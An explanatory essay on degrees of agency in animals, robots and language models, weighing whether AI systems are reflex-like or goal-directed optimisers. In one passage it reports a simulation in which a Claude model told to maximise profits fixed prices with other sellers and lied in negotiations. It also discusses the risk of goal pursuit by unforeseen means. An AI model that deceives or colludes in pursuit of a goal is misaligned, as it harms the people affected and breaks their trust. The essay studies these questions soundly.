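# Reactive and Goal-Directed Agents: Degrees of Agency and Whether Partial Agency Is Easy to Build

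## What separates a reactive agent from a goal-directed one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A reactive agent only responds to conditions, taking the action that matches each one. A goal-directed agent works out what its actions would lead to and chooses accordingly. Researchers disagree about which description fits current AI systems, especially those built on language models, and which will fit more capable ones. The answer matters for safety because a system that chooses actions for their results may achieve those results in ways that nobody specified in advance.

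Much of the imagery in this debate comes from the engineer Dean Wooldridge's account of a digger wasp in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). The female *Sphex* wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and brings it back as food for her young. She leaves the cricket on the threshold, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. Wooldridge reported that on one occasion this happened forty times, and that the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The repetition made her apparent prudence look like a routine. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) recounts that Wooldridge compared this behaviour to subroutines in a computer's permanent memory, which run whenever certain input appears, and used the comparison to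 argue that the human brain is a mechanism too.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the passage famous. Dennett quoted it in 1973 as an example of behaviour that can be explained mechanically, without appeal to what the wasp believes or wants. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he used it to name a fear about free will, that people might be like the wasp, only less obviously. Hofstadter gave the passage a wide audience in a 1982 column for *Scientific American*, and World Wide Words' *Sphexish* traces the adjective to that column. Behaviour is sphexish when it looks intelligent but repeats mechanically once someone alters the circumstances. In *Sphex*, Hofstadter also proposes "antisphexishness" for the opposite quality and defines consciousness as having that quality to the highest possible degree, so the term allowed for degrees from the start.

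In the field, many wasps do drag the cricket in after a few trials, though NC State University's *Case Study* still teaches students that such behaviour is highly rigid. Even if the anecdote is unfair to the wasp, it describes a useful test. An observer watches something behave sensibly, changes one circumstance its routine doesn't allow for, and sees whether it still gets the job done.

### A thermostat and two cleaning robots

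Three household machines illustrate these terms. A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above. A cleaning robot with fixed rules leaves its dock when a sensor detects dust in the kitchen, drives through the kitchen door, sweeps until the reading drops, and drives back. A second cleaning robot has the same job and sensor, but it also uses a stored map of the flat to predict where each route would take it.

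On an ordinary day, nobody could tell the two agents apart by their behaviour. In each log, a reading drifts out of range, the machine switches on, the reading comes back and the machine switches off. The two robots might even leave identical tracks on the floor.

Each machine has a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into what it does. The thermostat's policy fits on one line. A system can store its policy or work it out afresh each time, so two machines can share a policy, at least in the situations anyone has tried, and still work completely differently inside.

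The thermostat and the rule-following robot are reactive agents because present conditions trigger their actions, and they don't predict or compare outcomes. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) similarly describes purely reactive agents as responding in fixed ways to predetermined conditions, and gives a motion-sensitive light switch as a minimal case. A machine with memory can still be reactive. If the robot records which rooms it has swept, the record only changes which rule applies now. AI courses call such machines reflex agents with internal state, to distinguish them from simple reflex agents.

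The mapping robot has a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. It plans by comparing the predicted results of several routes before moving. It is a goal-directed agent because it selects actions for the outcomes it expects and changes them when those expectations change.

The standard way to write this down uses a utility function, which assigns a number U to each outcome. For each available action *a* the agent computes an expected utility,

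EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and P is the agent's probability for each, given what it has observed. A perfectly consistent agent always picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a clean kitchen reached through the door is worth 10, a clean kitchen reached the long way through the hall is worth 7 (it drains the battery), and a dirty kitchen is worth 0. Suppose also that the hall is always clear. If *p* is the probability that the door is clear, the door route scores 10*p* and the hall route scores 7. At *p* = 0.95 the robot takes the door, exactly as the fixed rule would have it do. Below *p* = 0.7 it takes the hall.

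The agents respond differently when their surroundings change. If someone leaves a window open in January, the boiler runs all night because the thermostat has no rule about windows. If someone leaves a crate in the kitchen doorway, the rule-following robot drives into it and backs off. The dust reading is still high, so the same rule fires and the robot drives into the crate again, repeating itself like the wasp at her burrow. When the mapping robot's camera detects the crate, *p* falls to 0.05. The door route now scores 0.5 against 7 for the hall route, so the robot goes through the hall. Its expectations have changed, but its utility function has not.

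One such test is weaker evidence than it seems. The first robot would pass if an engineer added the rule "if something blocks the door, use the hall." In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines an extreme version, a machine made of a huge number of "if X then Y" reflexes that reliably tidies a house but has nothing in it that would look for new ways to do so. An observer can just as easily mistake a planner for a reflex machine, because the mapping robot will also fail at the crate if its map leaves out the hall.

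A sharper test is to change what the robot expects without changing the room. If we add a crate to the mapping robot's map where there is none, the robot will take the hall even though the door is open. The rule-following robot has no such entry to change. In this sense, a goal-directed agent acts *because of* the outcomes it expects. The rule-following robot's behaviour also serves a purpose, but the engineer who wrote its rules did the predicting.

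Real planners follow the formula only partly. With four possible moves at each step, a plan of ten steps means choosing among 4¹⁰ sequences, a little over a million, and a plan of twenty steps among about a trillion. Any physical machine therefore relies on heuristics, rules that work in common cases without computing the outcome, such as "head for the nearest dirt". Grace notes that full utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so everything that pursues goals, including people, falls short of it. Chai and Railton say that wired-in behaviour requires less cognition and works well in recurrent circumstances, but is less flexible when they change.

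The usual definition of a rational agent does not separate reactive agents from goal-directed ones, because it judges an agent by its results. *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook (Russell and Norvig, 1995), says that as a first approximation, a rational agent takes the action that will make it most successful. The rule-following robot may meet that standard in a flat where nobody ever moves a crate.

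### How a language model becomes an agent

One can find the robots' rules by reading their programs, but nobody wrote the rules inside a language model. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short account for lay readers, describes the company's AI assistants as "grown" through training, unlike normal software.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and its training has two main phases. In pre-training, the network reads the opening of a document and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Developers adjust the weights to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeat this over an enormous body of text. Nothing in this phase rewards an effect on the world, but Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires a grasp of multiplication, and that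 continuing a story about two rivals for a job requires some model of what each of them wants. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly through further examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and developers adjust the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from rewards based on checking an answer, as with mathematics or code. Willison (2025), in *2025*, a yearly review of the field, traces the rise of rewards based on checking to OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, and found that by the end of 2025 nearly every major laboratory offered "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

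The model by itself still only takes in and puts out text. A scaffold, the software around it, supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold gives the model a goal in plain language and a list of commands it may issue. When the model's output contains a command, such as "run the tests", the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. An agent repairing a program might run the tests, read the error, open the faulty file, edit it and rerun the tests. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold stops it. In an example from Chai and Railton, an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket for a given evening may look up showtimes and reviews and consider the user's known preferences before buying, though the request mentioned none of those steps.

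It is unclear whether a language model run in a loop is reactive or goal-directed. Each call looks reactive, because a fixed set of weights determines how likely each continuation of the text is. Over the whole loop, however, the text often contains predictions and comparisons of options, and the later actions seem to depend on them. Reinforcement learning does not settle the question, since a reward for passing tests would strengthen a planner just as much as a large set of habits that happen to pass them. A chain of thought does not settle it either, because it could be the comparison that selects the action or a learned imitation of how people write when they deliberate.

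Even people who build these systems leave the question partly open. Marks and colleagues take agency to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring the preferred states about. They accept that AI assistants sometimes behave this way. In one simulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. They cannot yet say whether the agency belongs only to the assistant, a character whose behaviour the network predicts much as it would predict a character in a story, or whether the network has aims of its own. They add that agency has no well-established definition and that the concept may not suit these systems.

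### Three views, and where they part

On the first view, AI systems are elaborate reflex machines that seem purposeful because training has stored responses to an immense number of situations. If so, agent-like behaviour is hard to produce, imperfect, and likely to break down in circumstances that differ from those in training.

The opposing view is that sufficiently capable systems will be strongly goal-directed, because hard tasks call for choosing actions by their results and training favours whatever succeeds at them. Such systems would pursue an outcome despite obstacles, using methods their developers had not foreseen. As the systems improved, their choices would come closer to fitting a single utility function.

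Others think that agency comes in degrees, perhaps along several dimensions, so a system can steer toward an outcome in some situations, or by some routes, but not in others. Some of them, including Grace, think this partial agency may be useful enough to build on purpose and may face little pressure to become stronger.

These views are more compatible than they sound. For example, someone could think that today's systems are mostly reflexive but that their successors will not be. The disagreement is about five questions.

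- Can stored responses cover a large world? One extra rule got the first robot past the crate, but a city contains a great many crates. If the number of rules grows faster than any training process could supply them, competence across varied situations is evidence of something that computes its responses.
- What does training actually produce? Grace's guess in 2022 was that the machine learning of the day yielded something closer to the reflex machine than to a maximiser, with the caveat that present systems were not the ones to worry about.
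- Does behaviour grow more consistent with capability? An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples fits no utility function, and would pay a little for each swap round the circle until it had nothing left. That gives it a reason to repair its preferences, but a reason to repair them is no guarantee that a real system will do so, or that the repair will work.
- What does agency cost to build? If it falls out of training for other purposes, developers may get it without asking. If every further step of reliable goal pursuit takes deliberate engineering, they have more say over how much of it exists.
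- Does partial agency last? Buyers may want systems that take on ever more of the strategy themselves, or a system may alter itself toward greater consistency. Then again, an owner who wants a clean kitchen may prefer a robot that never looks for new ways to get one.

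## How wasps and rats behave when the situation is changed

The forty repetitions in Wooldridge's anecdote come from a real experiment that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879, but Wooldridge passed on only part of the result. Fabre moved one yellow-winged *Sphex*'s cricket away forty times while she was inspecting her burrow, and he gave up before she did. The other wasps he tried in that colony behaved the same way, and so did the next generation a year later.

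Fabre then tried a colony some distance away. After two or three trials, a wasp there took the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. At another site the next day, he again found a wasp that repeated the same routine every time. Fabre concluded that the wasps that changed their behaviour were a minority. Keijzer, who calls the procedure the cricket test, points out that Fabre gave no reason for treating them as the exception, though doing so suited his view that insects act on instinct and cannot reason.

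### The cricket test after Fabre

Keijzer describes five later studies that used the test, the last published in 1985. Their results vary as much as Fabre's did.

George and Elizabeth Peckham tried this test around 1900 on a single *Sphex ichneumonea*, a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. They were American entomologists who accepted Darwin's theory and expected behaviour to vary. On the first day, the wasp went back down alone four times, then seized the grasshopper by the head and pulled it in without pausing. She dropped the routine after four removals again the next day, and after seven on the last day. She could evidently do without the inspection, but she began each day with it and did not give it up any sooner on later days.

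The Dutch biologist G. P. Baerends (1941) studied *Ammophila campestris*, a small digger wasp that hunts caterpillars. If he moved the caterpillar while a wasp was visiting her nest, he could make her repeat the visit up to twenty times before she dragged the caterpillar in without another. Walter Teschner (1959) found the same maximum in that species, but only three or four repeats in its relative *Ammophila sabulosa*. One wasp from another genus repeated the visit fifteen times, then came up and seized her caterpillar before Teschner could move it. Ribi and Ribi (1979) saw the Australian *Sphex cognatus* repeat the visit several times and then go straight in.

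Jane Brockmann (1985) ran the most systematic version of this experiment, as part of a five-year study of the Peckhams' species. She tested 31 wasps, placing each one's prey in 16 places, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres from the entrance in four directions. One of these places was where the wasp had left the prey herself. Brockmann used the other 15 in random order and finished with the wasp's own spot, from which the wasp always drew the prey in.

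Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times. Ten broke the loop by drawing the prey in from one of the other places. Five gave up looking for their missing prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. In a retest of 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke it.

Repetition was therefore common, but most of the 31 wasps did not repeat to the end. Twelve did, and because Brockmann stopped at 15, we don't know whether they would have continued indefinitely.

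The last placement suggests that the repeating wasps may have been following a simple rule: if the prey is in the right place when the wasp comes out, she pulls it in, and if it isn't, she carries it back and inspects again. The behaviour repeats because the experimenter keeps restoring the condition that triggers the carrying and inspecting, not because the rule contains an endless loop. A wasp following this rule would be a reactive agent in this part of her work, although the ten wasps that broke off must have had something more than the rule.

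### What the inspection is for

A wasp that checks her burrow again after fetching the cricket may have good reason to. Teschner noticed that some *Ammophila sabulosa* go in head first, turn round inside and come out facing the prey. The visit puts these wasps in position to pull, so to pass the cricket test they would have to learn a different movement, turning at the entrance. It is unclear from Fabre's account whether his wasps also turned round inside.

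Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to another problem, which is that prey easily gets stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes back up. Caterpillars slide away on sandy slopes, and Teschner watched one wasp lose hers this way six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped it by the middle instead of the front, hauled it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs while she turned round.

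Parasites are another possible reason for the repeated visits, since insects whose young eat another's stored food can enter an unguarded burrow. The evidence for this is thinner. Rosenheim (1987) warned that biologists had explained almost every part of these wasps' nesting as a defence against parasites, on very little data. *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment* (Rosenheim, 2021) reported that *Ammophila dysmica*, which gives each nest one or two caterpillars, cuts its provisioning short when it detects parasites. At least one digger wasp therefore acts on signs of parasites, but this does not establish that the repeated visits in the cricket test are checks for them.

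Baerends found the best evidence that an inspection can matter in the same species that he could make repeat itself twenty times. By marking individual wasps, he and his wife found that each female looks after several nests in stages. She digs a burrow, stocks it with one caterpillar, lays an egg, closes the burrow temporarily and works on another nest. After a day or more she returns without prey, looks inside, and later brings one or two more caterpillars. On a third round she inspects the nest again, brings a final three or more caterpillars, and seals it for good.

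To find out whether these visits were inspections, the couple replaced natural burrows with plaster ones, in which they could count the caterpillars and add or remove some. The wasps adjusted how much food they brought according to how much they had found remaining and how much the larva had grown. One inspection affected how much a wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next, so she was remembering the state of several nests at once.

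This finding rules out the idea that the wasp's behavior is a single fixed sequence, since the same wasp can adjust sensibly to one change in her surroundings and repeat the same steps after another. She could still be a reactive agent with a memory, following a rule such as "if the larder was low this morning, bring more".

### Why the rigid version survived

Wooldridge had no background in the study of insects. Keijzer found Wooldridge's likely source in *The Science of Life* (1931), a popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The paragraph that describes the forty repetitions then describes the Peckhams' wasp, which eventually dragged her prey in. Wooldridge left out that result and Fabre's name, so his readers in computing and brain science had no hint of contrary evidence and no easy way to look for it. Merow still knew of no evidence against the story in 2013, when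 writing *Wasps on Autopilot*, a magazine essay that gently mocks the experimenters' confidence.

Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. The philosophers Newen and Bartels (2007) knew the example was in doubt but used it anyway because they thought the general idea was clear enough.

Keijzer suggests that people keep telling the story because it is useful to both sides of an old argument about the mind. Those who think the mind is separate from matter can cite the wasp as proof that mere instinct may look like intelligence, while those who think the mind is a mechanism can cite it as proof that a mechanism may produce intelligent-looking behaviour, perhaps including our own.

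Keijzer also suggests that the wasp in the cricket test may suddenly look like a machine because the experimenter seems to have complete control of her. Barrett and Johnson (2003) found that displays which usually look alive stop looking alive when the viewer controls them. Keijzer says the hypothesis still needs testing. If it is right, the impression that something is "only a reflex" depends partly on who is in control, and is poor evidence about how the thing works.

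In a later talk, Keijzer observed that people now retell the story more critically, as a case of underestimating insects. That retelling can also go too far, because more than a third of Brockmann's wasps did behave much as Wooldridge described, for as long as she tested them.

### Changing what a rat wants

Moving the cricket changes the wasp's surroundings. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson (1981) developed a test that changes what an animal wants while keeping its surroundings the same.

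A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets looks purposeful. Psychologists call the press a goal-directed action if the rat presses because it expects a pellet and wants one. They call it a habit if the lever triggers the press because food has followed presses in the past. A habit is a learned version of what a reactive agent does. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the difference as whether the animal acts with a representation of the goal in memory. While the food keeps coming, both kinds of rat press the lever, so nobody can tell them apart. A test called outcome devaluation separates them in three steps.

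1. The researcher trains the rat to press a lever for pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researcher makes the pellets unattractive. One way is to let the rat eat some and then give it lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Another is to let it eat until it is full.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing. The researcher counts its presses and compares them with those of rats for which the pellets kept their value.

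The rat has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the rat can adjust straight away only if it knows that pressing produces pellets and can judge the pellets by what it wants now. If it presses less, it has combined the two and the action was goal-directed, but if it presses as much as before, the action was a habit.

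The expected-utility formula for the cleaning robot gives the same prediction. The value of pressing is

EU(press) = P(pellet | press) × U(pellet).

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, which simulates the procedure, sets the value of the food at 1 during training and −1 after poisoning. If pressing the lever and then going to the food tray always produces a pellet, the expected utility of this sequence falls from 1 to −1, and a goal-directed rat should stop. A habit is a stored link between the lever and the press, and the poisoning does not change that link.

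The lever must be empty during the test because a habit can also weaken through direct experience, which a researcher could mistake for foresight. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats given amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation. When the lever delivered no food, rats that had learned to associate the pellets with nausea pressed it as often as the others. When it delivered pellets again, those given no further drug pressed less, because each nauseating pellet punished pressing.

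Fullness is another complication, since an animal that has just eaten may press less for any reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers controlled for this by giving each mouse 45 minutes with a flavoured drink before each test, using the flavour it had worked for on one day and a different flavour on another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one, so they were responding to the reduced value of that particular reward.

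Adams (1982) found that rats pressed less for the devalued food after moderate training but kept pressing after extensive training, even though the lever, the food and the nausea were the same. Repetition had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit, and many later experiments found the same.

Overtraining does not always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions and still pressed less for it when they had just had some. Over time, some rats grew more sensitive to the change in value and others grew less sensitive.

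A single rat can also be under both kinds of control at once. The amphetamine-exposed rats kept pressing the lever for food that had made them ill, but they visited the food tray less often, which shows that the nausea treatment had worked. In the same test, habit governed the pressing while the value of the food governed the visits. De Wit and colleagues also cite brain lesion experiments as evidence that rodents have separable systems for the two kinds of control. So whether an animal is reactive or goal-directed may have no single answer, since it can depend on which behaviour one measures and how often the animal has practised it. A mixed answer is equally possible for an artificial system.

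Insects show something similar. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* reports that thirsty crickets learned, over four trials, that an odour came with water. The next day the researchers let them drink their fill, and the crickets no longer preferred the odour. Control experiments ruled out that drinking had dulled their senses or movements. After extended training, however, crickets still preferred the odour when they were no longer thirsty. Honey bees also respond less to an odour once the sugar it signals has come with bitter quinine. These animals were reacting to a signal, which is simpler than choosing an action for its result, but after brief training their reactions depended on an expected outcome and its current value.

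### Failed attempts to train habits into people

If practice turns a rat's actions into habits, it should do the same to people. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2018, only one experiment had shown this effect in people. In that experiment, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days of training kept pressing for it.

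De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to make people act from habit by giving them extra practice, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists by pressing a left or right foot pedal when a warning appeared. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist's electrodes and told the students so. Students acting from habit would keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist, but those with more practice were no more likely to do this. Extra practice also had no effect in a version with loud noises, another task with rewards and two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

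Pool et al. and Gera et al. then repeated the snack experiment, and again the length of training made no difference. But this time most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of. Both teams took this to mean that the task creates habits so readily that one day of training is enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *The evaluation of devaluation* that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot, and they might have been collecting it for later. To remove that motive, the team replaced the snacks with money and then made one of the two rewards count as a loss. Among 107 participants, about two thirds clearly adjusted their behavior, and most of the rest adjusted somewhat. Failures to adjust were rarer after three days of training than after one, whereas habit formation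 should have made them more common.

People who still liked the devalued reward changed their behaviour least. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments. The correlations are modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so lingering desire probably does not explain every person who kept pressing. But the pattern still undermines the claim that most of them had formed a habit in a day.

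Someone who presses for a snack to take home produces the same data as someone who presses out of habit. The cricket test has the same weakness, because the experimenter counts each new inspection as a mistake, although inspecting again may protect the nest under ordinary conditions. A subject can fail either test because the experimenter misjudged what the subject had reason to do. The same problem arises when someone changes a task to test an AI agent, so they need to check that the agent had the information to notice the change and a reason to act differently.

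The other standard test for habits, contingency degradation, has not worked on people either. In this test, the researcher keeps the reward as attractive as before but arranges for responding to prevent it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports the negative result.

Time pressure does bring out human habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to match four signals with four responses. Some people practiced in one session and others over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the signals. People with four days of practice gave the old response more often than the others, but only on trials where they had to answer almost immediately. When they had a little longer, they answered correctly, and the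 extra practice made no difference.

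## The case that AI systems are elaborate reflex machines

The overtrained rats kept pressing because of one stored link between a lever and a movement. Grace's tidying machine has a huge number of such links. Each is a simple rule, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north" or "if the hands are by the legs and the body is in the kitchen, raise the hands to the waist." Together the rules resemble a map covered in arrows, giving each part of the machine a direction to move in for every state the machine can be in. A designer could draw the arrows so that following them from almost anywhere in an ordinary house leaves the house tidy.

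The machine never looks for new ways to tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to find strange ones, such as locking the family out. It is also unreliable in a house very different from those its designer had in mind. Grace also sees no pressure on it to become more consistent. A system can make itself more consistent only if something leads it to examine and change itself, and a table of tidying reflexes has no such mechanism unless someone adds one.

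The view becomes harder to refute once the stored responses include intellectual ones. Grace pictures a future in which some AI systems try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They write strategies and forecast the market, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the behaviour pattern their developers gave them. Certain situations could trigger planning as a response, in the same way that others trigger simpler responses. Writing a plan would then be only weak evidence that an AI system would pursue its goal by any means available.

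Grace guessed tentatively that machine learning produced something closer to this machine than to a maximiser. She didn't know what kind of system training most naturally yields, and her guess predates reasoning models. But robots and programs that engineers built by hand in the 1980s also support the idea that reflexes can accomplish a lot.

### A robot without a central planner

Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a mobile robot needed separate systems for sensing, planning and carrying out the plan. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the work by behaviour instead. He built a complete controller for one simple behaviour, debugged it, and left it running while he added another layer on top. Each layer consists of small modules that pass messages along fixed connections. A module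 has a handful of internal states and a little memory, and no module controls all the others. A higher layer takes control by blocking a message inside a lower layer and substituting its own.

The robot had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, and its bottom layer kept it from hitting things. One module turned the sonar readings into a map of nearby obstacles. Another treated each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and added up the pushes. If the total was large enough, a module called Runaway sent the robot in the direction of the combined push. A module called Collide stopped the robot when something was directly ahead. With only this layer running, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways.

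The next layer makes the robot wander. One module picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. A module called Avoid treats that heading as a pull and adds it to the pushes:

direction of travel = pull of the heading + sum of the pushes from obstacles.

Suppose the pull is due north with a strength of 1, and an obstacle one metre away pushes with a strength of 1. A box two metres to the north-east pushes with a strength of ¼, so the robot veers about 12 degrees west of north. If the box is one metre away, the robot veers about 68 degrees and gets around it without representing a path.

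The exploring layer chooses destinations for the robot. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module suspends the wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. A module called Pathplan takes the direction and distance of a target, sends headings to Avoid, and adds up the robot's actual movements to detect when it has arrived. The robot swerved when people walked in front of it, but it still reached its target.

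Sometimes a faulty sonar reading put the target behind a wall. The wall's push then roughly cancelled the target's pull, and the robot stopped. The rule-following robot in the kitchen doorway would have stayed stuck. But Brooks's robot got away because being idle triggered a new search, even though it never worked out that the wall was in the way.

Brooks argued that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that an observer may read the complexity into the creature. Brooks (1990) later presented work of this kind as "an alternative route to Artificial Intelligence". His robot is a reactive agent with some memory, since none of its modules compares the results of alternative actions. He had shown how much a robot could do before it needed to plan, but he expected to add planning later. He had listed eight levels of competence, and the robot had only partly reached the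 third. Planning routes was the next level, and making plans to change the world was higher up the list.

### Acting without a stored plan

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays a fast video game called Pengo. In the game, bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks and kill it if they get close (Spector, *Situated Activity*). The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. The program represents things by their role, such as "the bee I am chasing", and its visual system finds whichever bee has that role at the moment, so the same rule can apply to any bee on the board. A simple logic circuit uses this information to choose the next move afresh at every moment.

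*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes a case where no block lines up with the bee. The penguin has to kick one block against another so that the first block stops in line with the bee, then kick the first block again. A conventional planner would write out four steps and keep checking that they still applied, but Pengi, the program that controls the penguin, has no stored plan to check.

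Pengi's designers rejected the description of it as a reflex machine, although this makes it sound like one. They said that its improvisation involved ideas about what might happen next, and complained that another researcher had attributed the opposite view to them. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) flatly denied that Pengi was reactive. Pengi is evidence that a program can act purposefully without a stored plan or an explicit model of its world, but it had some foresight.

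Chapman's next program, Blockhead, is a better example for the reflex view. It copies a tower of lettered blocks by moving a few markers around its field of view. One marker sits on the block to copy, another on a loose block with the same letter, and a third on the top of the loose block's pile. If the last two markers are in different places, something is on top of the loose block, so Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. If they are in the same place, the loose block is free and Blockhead adds it to the copy. A circuit of 152 logic gates handled 45 blocks correctly in every possible arrangement, without a model of where all the blocks were.

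Chapman accepted that Pengi worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice and could not recognize some kinds of novel situation. He also thought that many tasks require plans. He wrote that most of the work in designing such a system lay in describing and exploiting the regularities of its domain. People did that work for Pengi and for Brooks's robot, whereas a language model gets its responses from training. These systems are therefore a precedent for language models only if training also tends to produce reflexes, rather than something that predicts the consequences of its actions.

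### How rare optimisers are

Machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that training tends to produce single-minded pursuit of a goal. He calls acting only for one well-defined goal "an extremely strong constraint" and expects it to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more intelligent and therefore more complex. He observed that when language models misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Their mistakes were poorly conceived and depended on small details of wording or on chance. This observation also predates reasoning models.

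He doesn't think reinforcement learning automatically solves the problem, because the system being trained usually has no fixed target. It learns partly from out-of-date data, and often from a second network that is still learning. He compares this to a non-conservative dynamical system, which can go round in circles without getting closer to anything because, unlike a ball rolling into a bowl, it has no fixed landscape to determine which way is down.

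*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein also co-authored, extends the argument to language models. A dynamical system is anything whose present state leads to its next state by some rule. A language model qualifies because each word it produces changes the text from which it produces the next. An optimiser is a dynamical system that acts to reduce one fixed quantity, called a loss. The paper points out that optimisers have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, in the same sense that a line drawn on a dartboard has no area, so a random dart has no chance of landing exactly on it. It concludes, "We should not expect AIs to act as optimizers without considerable effort".

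In a blog version, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for a system to progress steadily toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which it can vary. They did not test whether any of this explains their experimental results, which concern how inconsistent models' errors are.

The claim about measure zero depends on how strictly one defines an optimiser. Imagine a point at position (*x*, *y*) that moves with velocity (−*x* + *by*, *cx* − *y*), where *b* and *c* are fixed numbers. Let the loss be L = ½(*x*² + *y*²), which is lowest at the origin. The point takes the steepest route downhill only if *b* and *c* are both exactly 0, and randomly chosen values have no chance of that. But the loss changes at the rate

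dL/dt = −*x*² + (*b* + *c*)*xy* − *y*²,

which is negative everywhere except the origin as long as *b* + *c* is between −2 and 2. A whole band of imperfect optimisers therefore makes steady progress. With thousands of dimensions, such systems may still be a minute share of the possibilities, but their share is no longer zero.

A more basic problem with the argument is that the rarity of optimisers among all possible systems is very weak evidence of how often training will produce one. A critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), quotes a rebuttal generated by Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5: systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, as do systems that can do arithmetic. There are about 4 × 10⁷¹ ways to fill 50 characters with letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are gibberish, yet language models routinely write grammatical sentences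 because training is a directed search, not a random draw.

The post's author adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already making the "considerable effort" because they want systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. A co-author of the paper replied that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

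One of Hägele and colleagues' own experiments also suggests that training can produce approximate optimisers. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to copy the steps of a hand-written optimiser. Larger networks got closer to the minimum than smaller ones, though they still strayed from the optimiser's path. The task was unusually favourable for learning this, because the training data contained the optimiser's correct move for each position.

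The argument is still a reason not to assume that an AI system will optimise. Complexity and fluency alone don't make a system an optimiser, so training has to select for optimising behaviour. But only evidence from training can show how much effort that takes.

Hägele and colleagues also argue that random deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and that correction is hard in the real world because many actions are irreversible. This argument does not depend on how rare optimisers are. But correction can be simple when mistakes are reversible. Brooks's robot, for example, recovered from being pushed off course using little more than a running total of its movements.

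Even a sound argument that AI systems are inconsistent would not show that they are reflex machines. In an online discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader pointed out that his diagram places a thermostat among the most coherent systems, and objected that a simple reflex looks like the pursuit of a goal only in a narrow range of situations. A thermostat is about as reflexive as a machine can be, yet it is very consistent, while a planner with unreliable predictions could behave erratically. Erratic errors are therefore evidence against a single-minded maximiser, but they don't show whether a system stores its responses or computes them.

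### Whether people work this way too

People seem to be a counterexample, since they make plans that take years. One reply is that much human agency is also a collection of learned patterns, each triggered by its context. A student near the end of school may start comparing colleges because that is what people do at that age, without having worked out what would best serve a long-term goal.

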